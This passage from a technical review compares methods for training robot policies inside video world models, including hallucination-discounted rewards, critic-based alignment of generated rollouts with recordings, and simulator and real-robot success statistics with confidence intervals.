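Here $R$ is the original reward for a short stretch of video, $H$ is a hallucination score from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $H=0.5$, a success earns 0.85 instead of 1.

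A separate network estimates $H$ from the generated frames and the robot's actions. To train it, Chen and colleagues had the world model generate video for recorded actions, then compared the result with the recording on general visual features, depth and motion. They averaged these comparisons with an image-quality score from MUSIQ, a model that predicts how people would rate a picture. During imagined practice there is no recording, so the network has to detect unreliable video without one.

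To check this network, people marked 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one faithful clip, the network gave the hallucinated one the worse score 94% of the time. MUSIQ alone did so only 31% of the time (95% interval 14% to 48%), which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to have higher image quality. A reward for image quality would therefore have favoured the wrong clips in this sample, though the sample is small and comes from one simulator. MUSIQ also makes up a quarter of the target used to train the hallucination score, which may weaken that score.

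The discount helped on some tasks. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO averaged 63.7% success, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never updated its world model. The gain came mainly from one group, where success rose from 69.2% to 77.2%. On another, success fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, although a full-strength discount ($\alpha=1$) raised it to 66.2%.

A discount of this kind can't do much to correct wrong frequencies, because a clip of a hold can look reliable even when the model generates too many such clips.

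The table shows the real-robot gains over the starting policy for all three systems, with sampling error calculated from the reported success rates. The calculation for the second round of *World-VLA-Loop* uses an assumed 30 trials per task, the same number as in the first round.

| System | Trials per policy | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm | 90 | 51% | 80% | 29 (16 to 42) |
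| WoVR, Piper arm | 90 | 16% | 29% | 13 (1 to 25) |
| World-VLA-Loop, two rounds | 60 | 20% | 52% | 32 (15 to 48) |
| HaWMPO, G1 robot | 40 | 68% | 80% | 13 (−7 to 32) |

The first three gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but HaWMPO's could be. Results on the Piper arm, which has noisier sensing and less stable control, show how much the hardware limits performance. The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the robots and tasks differ.

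### Comparing whole rollouts with recordings

Liu, Zhu and colleagues try to correct the world model's dynamics directly. They start from a Cosmos 3 model and record a policy's attempts, both successful and failed. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The world model receives the first image of a recorded attempt and the actions that the robot took.
2. It generates four chunks of video, 3.2 seconds in all, starting each chunk from the last frame of the one before.
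3. V-JEPA 2 converts both the generated video and the recording into features.
4. A critic, which is a network that also receives the starting view, the task and the actions, scores each version.
5. The critic learns to score recordings above generated videos, and the world model learns to raise the score of its own videos.

The critic $D$ and the world model minimize

$$\mathcal L_D=\frac1s\Big(\mathbb E[D(\hat z,c)]-\mathbb E[D(z,c)]\Big)+\lambda_{\mathrm{gp}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{gp}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{world}}=-\frac{\lambda_W}{s}\,\mathbb E[D(\hat z,c)]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FM}}$$

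Here $z$ and $\hat z$ are the features of the recording and the generated video, and $c$ is the starting view, task and actions. The constant $s$ sets the scale, and the weights $\lambda$ balance the terms. The term $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{gp}}$ stops the critic's score from changing too steeply between similar videos, and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FM}}$ is the flow-matching loss on recorded frames, which keeps the picture sharp.

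With the limit on steepness, the gap between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of videos into the other. Suppose the features of a hold and a drop lie a distance $d$ apart. If the grip really holds 60% of the time but the model shows it holding 92% of the time, the Wasserstein distance is $0.32d$, and it reaches zero only when the frequencies match. In principle, such a critic can therefore correct how often the mug falls in generated videos. Pulling each generated video towards its own recording would not, because that favours a blend of the two outcomes when both are possible.

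The same scene and actions rarely occur twice in the recordings, so the critic has to learn outcome frequencies from similar attempts. The method resembles preference tuning in which the recording is always the preferred sample, except that it uses no human preferences and the critic receives the robot's commands.

The main test used 500 recorded attempts in LIBERO, 284 of them successful. For each attempt, every world model generated 12 seconds of video from the same starting image and actions, and a separate network scored how successful the result looked. AUROC is the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Object error is the average distance between the object's generated and true positions, in images 256 pixels wide. FID and FVD, which are lower when video looks more like real footage, were measured on the front camera.

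| World model | FID ↓ | FVD ↓ | AUROC ↑ | Object error (pixels) ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.712 | 9.02 |
| Ctrl-World | 26.5 | 82.4 | 0.610 | 9.03 |
| Self Forcing | 10.5 | 98.1 | 0.699 | 8.23 |
| GroundedDream | 9.0 | 35.8 | 0.849 | 5.47 |

Alignment cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 29% to 15% and the object error by 39%. The visual measures improved along with the dynamics for both the front and the wrist camera.

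Self Forcing shows that a world model can produce better frames with little gain in physical accuracy. The method trains the model to match a teacher model's videos, without reference to what happened after the robot's actions. It halved FID, but AUROC fell slightly and objects ended up only a little closer to the right place. Self Forcing isn't preference tuning, though, and it didn't improve every aspect of appearance, since FVD for the front camera got worse.

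Without the critic, training on the policy's own attempts and on continuing generated video raised AUROC to 0.791 and reduced the object error to 8.06 pixels. The critic added the rest of the gain, including most of the improvement in object position. When the critic received no actions, AUROC was 0.835 and the error was 6.98 pixels. In long rollouts of 25.6 seconds, alignment raised AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.665, so the model still put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

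Alignment also reduced the model's bias toward predicting success. All 25 attempts with a displaced bowl failed, and the aligned model predicted one success among them, down from nine before alignment. Across the 100 starting positions, it predicted a 59% success rate, close to the true 55%.

Policies were then trained in each model and tested back in the simulator. On two bowl-placing tasks, with three training runs each, average success was 73% and 77% after training in the unaligned model, and 88% and 97% after training in the aligned one.

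Optimization can drive a policy towards a world model's errors, so the researchers also checked for this exploitation by replaying imagined actions in the simulator. On one task, they scored how well the rewards matched what happened in the simulator, weighing successes and failures equally, with a maximum score of 100. Agreement rose during training from 63 to 80 in the unaligned model and from 70 to 86 in the aligned one, so the policies evidently didn't learn to exploit the models' errors on this task.

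### From 31% to 51% on a real robot

Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real two-armed robot with four tasks. They collected 80 recorded attempts per task and used the same recordings for the unaligned and the aligned world model. They then tested each policy in 50 trials per task.

| Task | Starting policy | After the unaligned model | After the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
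| Stand a bottle upright | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| Put a pen in a container | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| Stack cups | 17 | 19 | 24 |
| Insert a test tube | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Total out of 200 | 62 (31%) | 78 (39%) | 102 (51%) |

With 200 trials, each overall rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, or about 4.9 points for the two trained policies:

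$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times0.61}{200}+\frac{0.51\times0.49}{200}}\approx0.049$$

The aligned model's advantage is therefore 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 22. The paper's own test, which compares the policies task by task, gives $p=0.016$. The full gain over the starting policy is 20 points, with an interval of 11 to 29. The 8-point gain from practice in the unaligned model is less certain, because its interval of −1 to 17 includes zero.

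Almost half of the aligned model's advantage came from the pen task, and the differences on the other three tasks are too small to establish separately. These intervals cover only random variation between trials. Retraining the same policy would add more variation, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points when measured in the simulator.

The "unaligned" world model had not gone through this alignment stage, but it had not been preference-tuned either. The 12 points therefore measure how much a policy gained when its world model predicted the results of actions better, and they don't measure how much it would lose if the model were tuned for appeal.

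None of the studies here trained the same policy in a world model both before and after that model was tuned on human preferences. The design of *GroundedDream* would suit that experiment. Both runs would use the same starting policy, reward model and number of updates, and the second world model would be a preference-tuned copy of the first. With 200 real trials per policy, the experiment would detect a loss of 14 points about four times in five, but a loss of 5 points only about one time in six.
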